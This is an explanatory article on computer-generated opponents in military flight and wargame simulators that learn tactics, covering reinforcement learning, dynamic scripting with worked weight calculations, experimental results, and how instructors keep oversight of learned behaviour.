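# Simulated opponents that learn tactics during training: methods, risks and oversight

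## Simulated opponents and what it means for them to learn on the fly

Armed forces use simulators to train people for fights that are too dangerous or too expensive to rehearse for real. A fighter pilot sits in a mock cockpit, an instructor watches from a console, and software simulates the rest of the battle, including the enemy. Usually that enemy follows handwritten rules that stay the same until somebody rewrites them. Researchers have been building opponents that learn their tactics from experience instead, and under some proposals the opponent would keep learning while people train against it. Trainees could then no longer win by memorising its habits, but its behaviour might change within days of an instructor approving it.

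### A lesson in evading missiles

*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on generating air combat behaviour, uses the example of a lesson on evading a long-range missile. The trainee flies toward airspace that an enemy fighter is patrolling. The fighter picks up the trainee on radar, fires from far beyond visual range and turns away. The trainee now has to break the radar lock or make the missile run out of energy before it arrives.

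The enemy fighter is a computer generated force (CGF), a simulated unit controlled by software. CGFs also play wingmen and civilian traffic, and a single CGF can stand for a whole platoon. *Modeling CGF Behavior with Machine Learning Techniques* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2016), a paper from a NATO research group, divides the work of building a CGF into a physical part (size, manoeuvrability, weapons, sensors) and a behavioural part. Behaviour is harder because the CGF has to fight the way the force it represents would.

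Militaries describe how a force fights in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). In the missile lesson, the enemy's tactic might be to shoot from long range and leave before the trainee can shoot back. The turn it makes after launch is a technique, and the fixed sequence of steps for locking the radar and releasing the missile is a procedure. Doctrine is a force's broader official guide to how it conducts operations, including when to use which capabilities. A CGF that flies superbly but ignores the doctrine of the force it represents is a poor stand-in, because it prepares the trainee for an enemy that behaves differently from the real one.

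### How people write an opponent by hand

A behaviour model is the program that selects a CGF's actions based on what the CGF observes. According to Toubman, three kinds of professional normally produce one in four steps.

A training specialist starts from what the trainees need to learn. If the objective is to evade long-range missiles, the specialist needs a CGF that fires them, and writes "long-range missile firing behaviour" into a specification. A subject matter expert who knows the real force then adds the type of missile and the manoeuvres the aircraft should make before and after firing it.

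In the third step, the programmer turns the specification into a program, which takes a good deal of interpretation. The program is usually a script, a finite-state machine (a set of modes such as patrol, attack and retreat, with conditions for moving between them) or a behaviour tree (a branching structure of conditions and actions that the computer re-evaluates many times during the fight). The simulator gives the CGF only a limited set of observations and actions. If the specification calls for a patrol but the simulator lets the aircraft set only its altitude and heading, the programmer has to work out which sequence of altitudes and headings amounts to a patrol.

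In the fourth step, all three validate the model, which means checking that it is a good enough representation for its intended use. The training specialist checks whether the CGF will help trainees reach the objective, the expert whether it behaves like the real force, and the programmer whether the specification was translated correctly. They fix the problems they find, and the model then goes into the simulator.

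Toubman and colleagues report that a half-hour scenario can take weeks or months to prepare this way, and that the finished behaviour is usually "set in stone", so anyone who wants a variation or a different level of difficulty has to alter the model by hand. One advantage of this rigidity is that the trainee faces the same model that three professionals approved.

### The reinforcement learning loop

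With machine learning, people define a score instead of writing rules. In reinforcement learning, the most common approach in air combat research, an agent (here, the program that flies the CGF) tries actions in a simulation and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing.

*Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes a small example in which an agent had to fly as wingman and hold a given position relative to a lead aircraft. At each step the agent observed the course and speed of the point where it should be, and the bearing and distance to that point. Its behaviour model, called a policy in reinforcement learning, turned these four numbers into an action, which was a desired course and speed. The simulation then moved both aircraft forward and returned a new observation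 and a reward between 0 and 1, which was highest when the wingman was exactly on its point and fell smoothly with distance. The learning algorithm used these rewards to adjust the policy so that it would collect more reward in future. Each run ended after six simulated minutes, and the next began from new random positions.

The rule that produces the score is the reward function. For formation flying it is easy to write, because every moment of flight can earn its own mark. The missile lesson is less obliging. By the time a missile hits or misses, the enemy fighter has climbed, locked its radar, fired and turned away, and it is unclear which of those actions deserves the credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Part of the answer is that the agent maximises the expected total of future rewards and not merely the next one:

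r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a hit ten steps from now is worth about a third of a hit now.

The agent also has to experiment, which creates a dilemma that Toubman illustrates with two actions. The agent has tried action *a*, which gave a reward of 50, but has never tried action *b*, so *b*'s value is still 0. It can exploit what it knows by repeating *a*, or explore *b*, which may turn out better or worse. A common compromise is to choose the action with the highest known value most of the time and a random action with a small probability, ε.

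In Q-learning, one of the algorithms that Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) review in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, each new result moves an action's stored value part of the way toward that result. If action *a* has a stored value of 50 and the next try yields a reward of only 20, a step size of 0.1 lowers the value to 47 (leaving later rewards aside). Learning in such small steps takes many tries. Strand and colleagues note that learning methods sometimes need millions of samples, which is why they built a simulator that runs much faster than real time.

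### Four things that people call adaptation

An instructor, a researcher and a vendor may all describe an opponent as "adaptive" and mean quite different things. In the missile lesson, the possibilities look like this:

| Kind of adaptation | What the enemy fighter does | What the next trainee meets |
|---|---|---|
| Switching among prepared behaviours | Sees the trainee turn to attack and changes from its patrol routine to its escape routine | The same set of routines |
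| Offline learning | Uses tactics it learned in thousands of simulated fights before the course began | The same frozen model |
| Learning between sessions | Flies by a fixed model all day; overnight, the learning algorithm updates that model from the day's recordings | A changed opponent |
| Learning within a session | Misses three times from long range, tries a closer shot, and keeps the change because it worked | A changed opponent, unless somebody resets it |

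Learning on the fly can happen during a session or between sessions. In both cases, experience gathered while the system is in use makes lasting changes to the behaviour model.

It can be hard for a pilot to tell whether a simulated opponent is learning during the fight or switching between skills it learned earlier. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fly simulated F-16s using three separate policies, one for attacking, one for getting behind the enemy and one for fleeing. A fourth policy, the commander, decides which of these to use as the fight unfolds. In simulated battles of ten against ten, with opponents that mixed the same three behaviours in fixed proportions, agents with a commander won 80% of the time. The team then connected the trained agents to VR-Forces, a widely used commercial simulation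 package, where people could fly against them with a joystick. A pilot who stopped fleeing and started chasing would see such an opponent change its behaviour within seconds. But the opponent is a frozen model choosing among skills it already has, which it learned beforehand in a separate environment because VR-Forces did not support learning.

Planning causes similar confusion. A chess program that runs a new search at every move responds to everything its opponent does, but it need not remember any of it after the game. The US Marine Corps has scheduled an online tournament, from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members fight a program by the company Strategy Robot in simulations of drone swarms and carrier strike groups. In an announcement quoted by Harper (2026) in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, the Marines describe the program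 as "not a scripted computer opponent" and say it "adjusts its strategy as the game unfolds". This describes adaptation during a game, but the quoted parts of the announcement do not specify whether the program carries anything over from one game to the next.

Researchers use the word "online" in different ways. Toubman uses it for behaviour that changes while a training simulation is running, whereas Gorton and colleagues write of agents that train offline and "execute online", meaning only that the finished agents act in the simulation.

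Switching from a frozen model to a learning one is a small technical step. Strand and colleagues explain that their agent can run without its learning algorithm, in which case the policy still produces actions but rewards no longer change it. *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman, 2021) describes an interface, built at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, in which a message sets the agent to training mode or execution mode. An organisation that owns such a system could therefore let its opponents learn on the fly by leaving a setting on, although that alone may not make them learn anything useful.

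Learning is hardest within a session. A person flying in real time supplies only a handful of engagements an hour, while some methods use millions of samples, and the opponent will use some of those engagements to explore moves that may turn out to be bad. Methods that start from more human knowledge need less data. Dynamic scripting, for example, only changes how often the opponent uses each of a set of expert-written rules. Learning between sessions is easier because data can accumulate from many trainees. A training school can also choose when to install the new version, for instance after a whole cohort has finished, so that everyone on the same course faces the same enemy.

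### Why trainers want adaptive opponents

Scripted opponents work well enough while trainees follow the textbook. When a US Air Force pilot in a simulator tries something subtle, novel or mistaken, the CGF tends to respond unrealistically or not at all, and a human operator often has to take over. That raises the cost of training and limits it to the hours when staff are available. Strand and colleagues describe two further effects. Pilots learn to exploit the weaknesses of a predictable enemy when they should be working on the objective of the lesson. Instructors, who are already in short supply, end up micromanaging the simulated aircraft, which limits how complex a scenario they can run and takes their attention away from the pilots.

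Toubman lists online behaviour adaptation as a potential benefit of machine learning, arguing that a computer-generated force that adjusts to trainees can keep them challenged. Van Oijen and Toubman imagine an opponent that adapts live to anything the simulator can measure, such as the trainee's performance or mental workload. They also suggest wargames in which the enemy changes from one game to the next.

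But much of the complaint about scripted opponents is that they are few and simple, which offline learning could fix. Van Oijen and Toubman themselves propose libraries of pre-trained behaviours from which a scenario developer picks. A trainee who meets a different fixed opponent each morning cannot memorise any of them, and the instructor still knows what is in the library. However, a library cannot supply a response to something its makers never anticipated, and Gorton and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict all the conditions that may arise in pilot training. The argument for learning on the fly depends on such situations, and on trainees who stay long enough to become familiar with the whole library. That argument may be weak for a short course. Even Toubman's thesis, which names online adaptation as a benefit, sets it aside and concentrates on producing behaviour models faster.

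Some lessons are better without adaptation. Gorton and colleagues cite a Swedish-led study by Källström and others that asked 25 pilots what they wanted from simulated agents. The pilots considered deterministic behaviour essential for basic training. They wanted challenging opponents only later, when practising procedures and whole missions, and for missions they also wanted the agents to follow doctrine. An instructor who needs every trainee to face the same missile from the same angle has good reason to prefer a script. If the opponent departs from the lesson plan, the instructor loses some control over the training.

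### What is in use

Commercial CGF packages have been slow to take up learning. A 2009 comparison found no package that could learn from examples or experience. About six years later, Toubman and colleagues re-examined those packages, along with others that militaries commonly used, and again found none with adequate means of learning. In 2021 van Oijen and Toubman checked the websites of such packages (eight according to their text, nine according to their table) and found no mention of machine learning. Six of the nine in the table advertised artificial intelligence, often in connection with an editor for behaviour that does not learn. The one exception they knew of was SimBionic, a separate behaviour editor that included dynamic scripting.

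A survey of websites is weak evidence of what software can do, although a vendor selling a learning opponent would presumably advertise it. Van Oijen and Toubman had also run into practical obstacles. Some packages became inaccurate when they ran faster than real time. Others could not speed up at all, or could not switch off their 3D graphics, which made them useless for the long runs that reinforcement learning requires. Nearly all had a programming interface that let customers attach a learning algorithm, but each customer would have to build the connection from scratch. Researchers tended to build their own small simulators instead, and agents that learn in one simulator are hard to transfer to another.

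MAK Technologies, the maker of VR-Forces, now promotes a prototype, NICO AI, which interprets mission plans and assigns tasks to simulated units. *Adaptive Readiness*, an article by MAK's parent company, ST Engineering, describes a US Army research project in which Boston Fusion used reinforcement learning agents inside VR-Forces to study command and control. Selmonaj and colleagues are working on a way to train their agents directly in VR-Forces. In March 2025, the contractor Top Aces unveiled an AI-driven simulated wingman that imitates the manoeuvres of advanced enemy aircraft, to add mass and complexity to exercises (ASDNews, 2025). These developments suggest that learned behaviour is getting closer to the tools that militaries use, but none is described as an opponent that learns from its trainees.

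Research has not reached that point either. Gorton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "a long way to go" from agents that perform adequately in separate tasks to agents that improve pilot training. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a summary of another doctoral thesis, reports that fighter pilots recognised the agents' learned team tactics from their own training. It still lists practice against adaptive opponents and tests with software and hardware in the loop as future work.

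The largest public plans come from the US Air Force and concern wargames, in which commanders and planners decide how to fight a campaign. In August 2025, the service sought a wargaming platform that adjusts to participants' decisions and uses reinforcement learning to mimic an adversary, according to a notice in SAM Daily (2025), a digest of federal contracting announcements. On 23 November, it issued a much bigger request for information from industry, the Department of the Air Force's *RFI* (2025). The service wanted simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time and hold tens of thousands of units, with "every entity" an autonomous agent that reacts to events. It also wanted developers to use reinforcement learning to build realistic adversaries that could play against a person, a team or another AI. DefenseScoop (2025) noted in its report on the request that older types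 of military wargames are slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

The Air Force's request does not clearly call for learning on the fly. An agent that reacts to events may only be switching among prepared behaviours, and using reinforcement learning to build an agent is offline learning. The Air Force did ask vendors for examples of "adaptive opposition", but that phrase could cover any kind of adaptation.

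The request has not led to a purchase either. On 14 April 2026 the Department of the Air Force added a note that it did not intend to issue a request for proposals, the step that would normally come before a contract. Development continued under the name WarMatrix. In January an Air Force official, Thomas Lawhead, still described WarMatrix as a concept in the works, according to Heckmann (2026), in *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*. By March more than 150 people were using it in a two-week wargame in Virginia. The U.S. Air Force's press release on that event, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, presents AI as a way to speed up analysis while people keep the central role in planning and in judging the outcome of moves. It does not mention an AI opponent. Briefing slides from later in the year, the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force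 AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix*, do include one, listing "User vs AI" as a line of work on a development roadmap that runs to 2032. The slides put the first software release in winter 2026 and the second in spring 2027.

On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's Studies and Analysis office, repeated that "we definitely plan to apply" AI tools to both the American and enemy sides of wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood also suggested building "personas of commanders and operators", and warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans. China, the adversary under discussion, has fought no major regional war in recent years that the United States could observe. Reinforcement learning can still produce an opponent that wins in the simulator without such observations, but those wins are not evidence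 that a Chinese commander would fight the same way.

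## Learning by re-weighting rules that experts wrote

An opponent that learns only by winning may end up fighting in ways that the force it represents never would. One remedy is to have experts write rules for everything the opponent can do, and let the computer learn only which rules to use. Dynamic scripting, a method from computer games, works this way. Game publishers had mostly avoided opponents that learn during play because they feared the opponents would learn to play badly. Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, tried to remove that fear by making sure that nearly every move the computer could choose was at least sensible. Toubman applied the method to air combat, partly because experts can read what it produces, and partly because handwritten rules reduce a vast number of possible situations to a manageable list.

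### The algorithm

Dynamic scripting starts from a rulebase, a list of if-then rules written by people. A rule for a fighter might be "if the radar shows an opponent, turn around." Each rule has a numerical weight, and the algorithm changes only these weights.

Before each fight, the computer draws a fixed number of rules from the rulebase to make a script. It does this by roulette-wheel selection, as if it were spinning a wheel on which each rule has a slot as wide as its weight. The probability of landing on rule *i* is

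wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of all *n* rules. If the wheel lands on a rule that is already in the script, the computer spins again.

The script then controls the agent during the fight. Whenever a rule's condition holds, the agent carries out that rule's action. If several conditions hold at once, a priority number chosen by the expert determines which rule goes first. Default rules at the end of the script make sure the agent always has something to do.

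After the fight, the computer gives the agent a fitness value *F* between 0 and 1. In Spronck and colleagues' game, this value combined the team's victory, the agent's own survival, the health of the team and the damage to the enemy. The weight of every rule that fired during the fight then changes by

ΔW = −⌊Pmax × (b − F) / b⌋ if F is below b

ΔW = ⌊Rmax × (F − b) / (1 − b)⌋ if F is b or more

Here *b* is the break-even fitness, at which nothing changes, Pmax is the largest penalty, Rmax is the largest reward, and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Spronck and colleagues set *b* to 0.3, Pmax to 70 and Rmax to 100, and started every rule at a weight of 100. A fitness of 0.65 is halfway between break-even and perfect, so the reward is 50 points. At a fitness of 0.15, the penalty is 35 points.

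The points come from the other rules. If *k* of the *n* rules fired, each of the remaining rules changes by

−k × ΔW / (n − k)

which keeps the total constant. A rule that was in the script but never fired counts as one of the remaining rules, so it gains weight after a defeat. Weights also have a minimum and a maximum (0 and 2,000 in the game), and the computer spreads any points that would break these limits over the rest of the rulebase. A rule with a weight of 0 drops out of the draw, but it can come back when other rules fail.

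### A worked example

Suppose a rulebase has five rules, A to E, each with a weight of 20, and every script uses two of them. The first script contains A and B. Both fire, the agent loses, and each rule's weight drops by a penalty of 9. The 18 points go to the other three rules, which gain 6 each. In the next fight the computer draws C and D, and the agent loses again.

| Rule | At the start | After A and B lose | After C and D lose |
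|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| B | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| C | 20 | 26 | 17 |
| D | 20 | 26 | 17 |
| E | 20 | 26 | 32 |

One defeat is enough to make the opponent's next script noticeably different. At the start, the chance of drawing A and then B is 20/100 × 20/80, or 5%. Drawing B and then A is equally likely, so the pair has a 10% chance. After the first defeat, this falls to 2 × 11/100 × 11/89, or about 2.7%, and the chance of a script with neither losing rule rises from 30% to 55%.

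The second defeat makes E the rule with the largest weight, although the agent has never used it. E's chance of being in the next script is now 58%, up from 40% at the start. A and B have also regained some of the weight they lost, so if the first defeat was bad luck, the agent will probably try them again.

The speed comes from this redistribution, because every fight changes the weight of every rule, including those the agent did not use. The algorithm also has only one number to learn per rule, because the experts' conditions already specify when each action makes sense.

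A win changes the weights just as fast. If A and B had won the first fight and earned 15 points each, they would have risen to 35 and the other rules would have fallen to 10. The chance of drawing the same pair again would have increased from 10% to 38%, even if they had won by luck.

### How many fights it takes

Spronck and colleagues tested the method in a simulated role-playing game, in which teams of two fighters and two wizards fought each other. A fighter's script had five rules from a rulebase of 20, and a wizard's had ten from a rulebase of 50. The opposing team followed tactics that the researchers had written, some of which never changed. The "consecutive" tactic, which the researchers considered closest to how many people play, kept the same approach until the team lost, then switched to the next.

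The measure was the number of fights until the learning team's average fitness over the last ten fights overtook the opponent's and stayed ahead for ten fights in a row. The lowest possible score is 10.

| Opponent's tactic | Random scripts, no learning | Dynamic scripting | Dynamic scripting with good starting weights | Monte Carlo control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | more than 241 | 53 | 17 | 97 |
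| Cursing | more than 217 | 44 | 13 | 114 |
| Defensive | more than 134 | 24 | 10 | 55 |
| Consecutive | more than 191 | 52 | 12 | 189 |

Monte Carlo control is a reinforcement learning method that stores the average result of each action in each situation. It did worst against the consecutive tactic because one more result hardly changes an average of a hundred, so the agent is slow to adjust when its opponent changes. Dynamic scripting adds or subtracts as many points in the hundredth fight as in the first. A simple form of Q-learning needed thousands of fights before it began to play well.

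Fifty fights is fast for a learning algorithm, but it is a lot for a pilot. In a later air combat experiment, 50 simulated fights took three and a half hours, without briefings or breaks. An opponent that starts from equal weights would still be learning for much of a short course. In the column with good starting weights, the researchers had raised the weights of rules that tended to do well against these same tactics, and the learning team pulled ahead almost at once. For a training school, this means doing most of the learning offline and leaving only the last adjustments for the course. However, all the opponents in Spronck and colleagues' tests were scripts, because the tests needed too many fights to use people.

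The averages also hide some very slow runs. Spronck, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Postma's *Online Adaptation of Computer Game Opponent AI* reports 21 runs of an early version of the method against the cursing tactic. Half needed 31 fights or fewer, but one needed 1,784. Luck in the first few fights had given good rules low weights or bad rules high ones, and the rulebase had trouble recovering. The 2006 version raised the maximum penalty from 30 to 70, and the slowest of its 700 runs took 480 fights. Two groups of trainees could still face opponents of quite different quality because a few early missiles happened to hit or miss.

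Trainers sometimes want an evenly matched opponent rather than one that wins as often as it can. Spronck and colleagues tried several ways of making the learning team play an even game. One lowers the maximum weight a rule can have by 10% after each win and raises it by 10% after each defeat. When the maximum is low, no rule can dominate, so the scripts become more varied and mostly mediocre. Another method, called top culling, lets weights grow past the maximum but stops selecting rules whose weights exceed it, so a winning team loses its best moves. An instructor could use the same controls, but an enemy that drops its best tactic because the trainee is losing may no longer fight as the real force would.

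### Aircraft that learn to work together

Fighters normally fly in pairs or fours, but a rulebase for one aircraft doesn't account for what its wingman is doing. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, handled this by letting the aircraft send each other messages. When an aircraft applied a rule, it announced its intention, such as "evading", and new rules gave the other aircraft possible responses. The algorithm then learned which exchanges worked by re-weighting these rules along with the others.

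In the experiment, two blue fighters learned to attack a red fighter patrolling a section of airspace. They had to shoot it down without losing either blue aircraft. Each blue fighter had 31 rules and used six at a time, plus the default rules. Whenever the red fighter lost, it switched to another of its prepared tactics, chosen at random. The researchers ran 100 learning episodes of 250 fights each, with and without messages.

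After the first 100 fights, the pairs that exchanged messages won 63% of the time and the others 53%. Over the whole learning process, the win rate of the pairs with messages was 20% higher in relative terms. They also learned faster, needing an average of 48 fights to have won half of the previous 20, compared with 84 for the pairs without messages. Individual episodes varied widely, with standard deviations of 48 and 78 fights, respectively.

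Because the weights are visible, the researchers could see what the aircraft had learned. The blue leader's highest-weighted rule was to turn toward an enemy that its wingman was evading. The wingman mostly took evasive action when its leader reported trying to avoid detection. Toubman and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to the new rules giving the aircraft more ways to evade, which mattered because a single loss ended the mission in failure. So the 20% may reflect the extra evasive rules more than the communication. Toubman's thesis later compared three forms of coordination and found that centralised coordination through messages won most often.

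Toubman also tested whether aircraft could reuse what they had learned in an easier fight. According to *Transfer Learning of Air Combat Behavior*, a report from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, the motive was that a second enemy makes realistic behaviour harder to learn, and the laboratory already had models that did well against one. With dynamic scripting, transferring this knowledge only requires copying the rulebase and its weights.

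In Toubman's experiment, two red aircraft fought a single blue one 150 times, and their win rate rose from 41% in the first fight to an average of 64% over the last 30. Toubman then copied their rulebases, with the learned weights, to a new pair of red aircraft that had to fight two blue ones. Another pair started the same task with fresh weights. The experiment covered four scenarios, in which the blue aircraft attacked without evading, held their fire until close range, evaded missiles, or used one aircraft as a decoy for the other. Toubman averaged the results over 150 runs of 150 fights. The pair with copied weights had a significantly higher win rate in the first fight and over the last 30, and it began to win more than it lost significantly sooner.

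This makes it easy to start a course with a competent opponent. It also means that an opponent that learns from one group of trainees can carry good or bad habits over to the next, unless somebody resets the weights.

### What it means that a person wrote every rule

The case for trusting dynamic scripting is that it can use only rules that an expert wrote. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues write in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour* (2016) that the algorithm does not alter the pieces of behaviour it works with, which they call a great step towards keeping learned behaviour in line with doctrine. After a day of learning, an instructor can open the rulebase, find every rule as the expert left it, and see from the weights which rules the opponent has come to favour. Few other learning methods offer anything comparable.

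Experts can check 31 rules in an afternoon, but the trainee fights a combination of those rules, and nobody has approved the combinations. Choosing six rules from the 31 gives 736,281 possible scripts, and two aircraft that choose independently can have more than 500 billion pairs of scripts, which is too many for experts to check.

Some of these combinations amount to tactics that nobody wrote. In Spronck and colleagues' game, one of the scripts that beat the consecutive tactic had a wizard spend the first round summoning creatures instead of defending itself. The wizard usually died, but the creatures then kept the enemy busy while the other three team members attacked. Each rule was sensible by itself, and none specified that a wizard should sacrifice itself. Such a surprise is welcome in a game, but in a simulator it could teach pilots to expect sacrifices from an air force whose doctrine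 forbids them.

By changing the weights, learning can reverse the order of two actions even when the script keeps the same rules. In both Spronck and colleagues' game and the 2014 air combat experiment, when two rules with equal priority applied at once, the one with the greater weight went first.

Toubman found a more basic problem in pretests for a trial with F-16 pilots. When a red aircraft was attacking one blue aircraft while under attack from another, small movements by the two blue aircraft kept triggering different rules, so the red one switched back and forth between attacking and defending itself. Toubman thought this might even be effective against other software, but it was too unlike a human pilot's behaviour to be acceptable in a simulator with people in it.

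Priorities do not solve this, because a high-priority rule takes precedence only while its condition holds. In the simulator used for Toubman's earlier experiments, the computer checked every script 50 times a second. A defensive rule could stop applying as soon as the enemy's radar lost the aircraft, and apply again a moment later. The script had no record of what the aircraft had been doing or why. Each rule may have been right when it fired, so an expert checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

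Readability also helps less here than people might expect. Toubman notes that as a script grows, the person building it has difficulty keeping track of how the rules might interact. Reviewers can readily find a bad rule by reading the rulebase, but they have to watch the aircraft fly to find bad combinations of rules.

### Building state machines instead of scripts

Toubman could have added more rules to suppress the wavering, but instead had the algorithm build finite-state machines, whose states keep track of what the aircraft is doing. An aircraft evading a missile stays in its evasive state until a specific condition is met, and until then it ignores rules that belong to other states.

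The ordinary algorithm could not build such machines, because a random draw might leave out a state or the only way to reach it. Toubman therefore gave it a template that fixes the states and the connections between them. For each item in the template, the rulebase holds one or more interchangeable versions. One version of a patrol state, for example, might send the aircraft back and forth between two points, while another sends it around a triangle. The computer makes a separate weighted random draw for each item and takes exactly one version, so every machine it builds is complete.

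The template also reduces the number of combinations. In the 2016 experiment, Toubman and colleagues took an expert-written tactic for two aircraft and divided it into ten states. The tactic came from Smart Bandits, a behaviour editor that the Royal Netherlands Air Force used. They then wrote eight alternative versions of some of these states, which gave each aircraft a rulebase of 18 rules. This allows at most 256 different machines per aircraft, compared with 736,281 scripts in the 2014 experiment. A computer could simulate all 256 before a course begins, but testing every pair would be much slower. Two aircraft have up to 65,536 combinations, which would take about six months of non-stop simulation at the speed of that experiment.

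The learning pair fought two aircraft that followed a fixed tactic. The researchers repeated each series of 50 fights ten times. Against a copy of the original expert tactic, a pair that did not learn won 46% of its fights. The learning pair won about 55% from the second fight onward and peaked at 80%. Against a second tactic, designed to beat the original, the pair without learning won 13%. The learning pair stayed around 50% for 27 fights, rose to 80% for about 15, then fell back to 50%.

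Each point on the curve comes from only ten fights, one from each repetition. A team that wins 55% of the time will win at least eight of ten fights about 10% of the time, so the isolated peaks against the first tactic could easily be luck. The 15 good fights in a row against the second tactic are harder to attribute to luck. The comparison with 13% is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the learning pair was already winning about half its fights early on, before it had much experience to learn from. Much of the gain over 13% probably came from having eight extra options. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that the extra options make the wins unimpressive by themselves. A pair that drew from the same 18 rules without learning, like the random scripts in Spronck and colleagues' tests, would have separated the effect of learning from that of the extra options.

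The researchers called the sudden drop "a certain brittleness" and thought chance events in the simulator had most likely caused it. They suggested that the system could store tactics that had worked well and return to them. Spronck and colleagues had already tried something similar by keeping the last 15 versions of the rulebase to fall back on, but the computer rarely needed them and they made no difference to the results.

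The experiment also tested what happens when the enemy changes tactics, as a human trainee might, by switching the fixed opponents to the other tactic after 50 fights. The learning pair's results dipped at once, settled between 40% and 60%, and reached their first peaks 28 and 35 fights after the switch. A trainee who found a new tactic would probably have finished the session by then. Toubman and colleagues proposed letting the learning opponents catch up between sessions, in simulations that run faster than real time, which they saw as a way to keep the greatest control over the results. An instructor could also check the updated opponents before anyone flies against them.

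### Switching the learning off

The 2014 paper describes two ways to use a trained rulebase. The learning can stay on, so that each fight against a trainee updates the weights, or the instructor can stop it, inspect the weights, and extract a fixed script by hand. An instructor who wants every trainee to face the same enemy has to fix the script, because even with frozen weights the computer draws a new one before every fight. In the worked example, the weights after two defeats would still allow all ten possible pairs of rules.

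For the trial with F-16 pilots, Toubman had four red aircraft learn in 40 simulated fights against one enemy formation and then in 40 against another. For each state, Toubman kept the version with the highest weight and discarded the rest. The pilots therefore flew against models that had stopped learning, and instructor pilots later judged those models from recordings. The trial is evidence about offline learning and could not show how the opponents would have changed if they had gone on learning from the pilots.

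American developers made a similar choice. Stottler Henke's *Building Adaptive Opponents for Pilot Training* describes a project for the Air Force Research Laboratory that combined dynamic scripting with SimBionic, an editor in which people draw an agent's behaviour as a network of connected steps. The learning version had 13 rules to choose from and trained in 60 runs of two aircraft against two. The developers then froze it for the evaluation to get more stable results. It did almost as well as a version using six of the 13 rules, which the developers had picked by hand. In a problem this small, a person could find a good combination without machine learning. The experts who judged realism had time to review only one model, a third one that the developers had built entirely by hand.

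### Where the rules come from

Dynamic scripting does not create new rules, so if a trainee discovers a manoeuvre that none of the existing rules can counter, changing its script will not help the opponent. This weakens the main argument for learning during training, because dynamic scripting can combine actions in ways its designers did not anticipate but can use only the actions they wrote into the rules. Monte Carlo control has an advantage here, as Spronck and colleagues concede, because it can discover that an action works in a situation where no designer would have written a rule to use it.

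Toubman ran into this limit when preparing the models for the pilots. The rules came from four models that professionals had written, and recombining them could only produce similar models. So Toubman added variants by hand, such as a turn of 90 degrees to the other side, and chose a few large changes over many small ones. Much of the computer's apparent creativity depended on which variants a person had thought to include.

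Writing rules takes a lot of work, which is a reason to automate that step as well. *Knowledge acquisition for adaptive game AI* (2007) compared three ways of filling a rulebase for a real-time strategy game. In the first, people wrote the tactics. In the second, an evolutionary algorithm (a program that repeatedly varies its candidates and keeps the best) found the tactics, and people translated them into rules. In the third, a program also did the translation. The fully automatic version performed best, and both versions with evolved tactics beat the handwritten one.

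That result challenges the safety argument, because the strongest rulebase in the comparison was also the one with the least human involvement. Toubman warns that such methods threaten the control that professionals need over the resulting behaviour. The rules would still be readable, but they would have been selected only because they win, not written by an expert to represent a particular force. Spronck and colleagues argue that evolution has to take place before dynamic scripting begins, because a large number of untested rules would slow the learning down. An expert could therefore review the new rules before the opponent uses them, and remove those that the real force would never follow. Somebody would still need to watch how the opponent flies when it combines the approved rules.

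## Learning new behaviour with neural networks, evolutionary search and language models

An opponent that relies on dynamic scripting cannot counter a manoeuvre that nobody wrote a rule for. Neural networks, evolutionary search and language models can each provide another way to match actions to situations. They need very different amounts of experience, which largely determines whether an opponent can learn during a course or has to learn before it starts.

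### A network that learned from the pilots it fought

In *Adaptive computer-generated forces for simulator-based training*, Teng, Tan and Teow (2013) let a simulated fighter keep learning while pilots flew against it in one-on-one dogfights. The fighter chose among 13 manoeuvres using 15 attributes of the situation, such as range, altitude and airspeed. Programmers had written each manoeuvre in advance, and fixed rules controlled the missiles and flares, so the fighter learned only which manoeuvre to use in each situation.

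Its behaviour model was a self-organising neural network, which can add units as it meets new situations. Each unit stores a situation, a manoeuvre, and an estimate of how well that manoeuvre works there. Before the first fight, the researchers converted the doctrine that drove the ordinary scripted opponent into if-then rules and loaded these into the network.

At each decision, the fighter either used what it knew or tried something else, and the simulation returned a reward. During the fight, the reward depended on how well the fighter kept out of the enemy's firing zone, how its altitude and speed compared with the enemy's, and how threatened it was. At the end, it was 1 for shooting the enemy down, 0.5 if time ran out and 0 for losing. The estimate Q for manoeuvre *a* in situation *s* then changed according to a version of Q-learning:

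Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × error × (1 − Q(s, a))

error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, α the step size and γ the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. The error is the gap between how well things turned out and the earlier estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 and the manoeuvre ends the fight with a kill, which earns a reward of 1. No situation follows, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, to 0.58. If the fighter had lost, the estimate would have dropped to 0.28.

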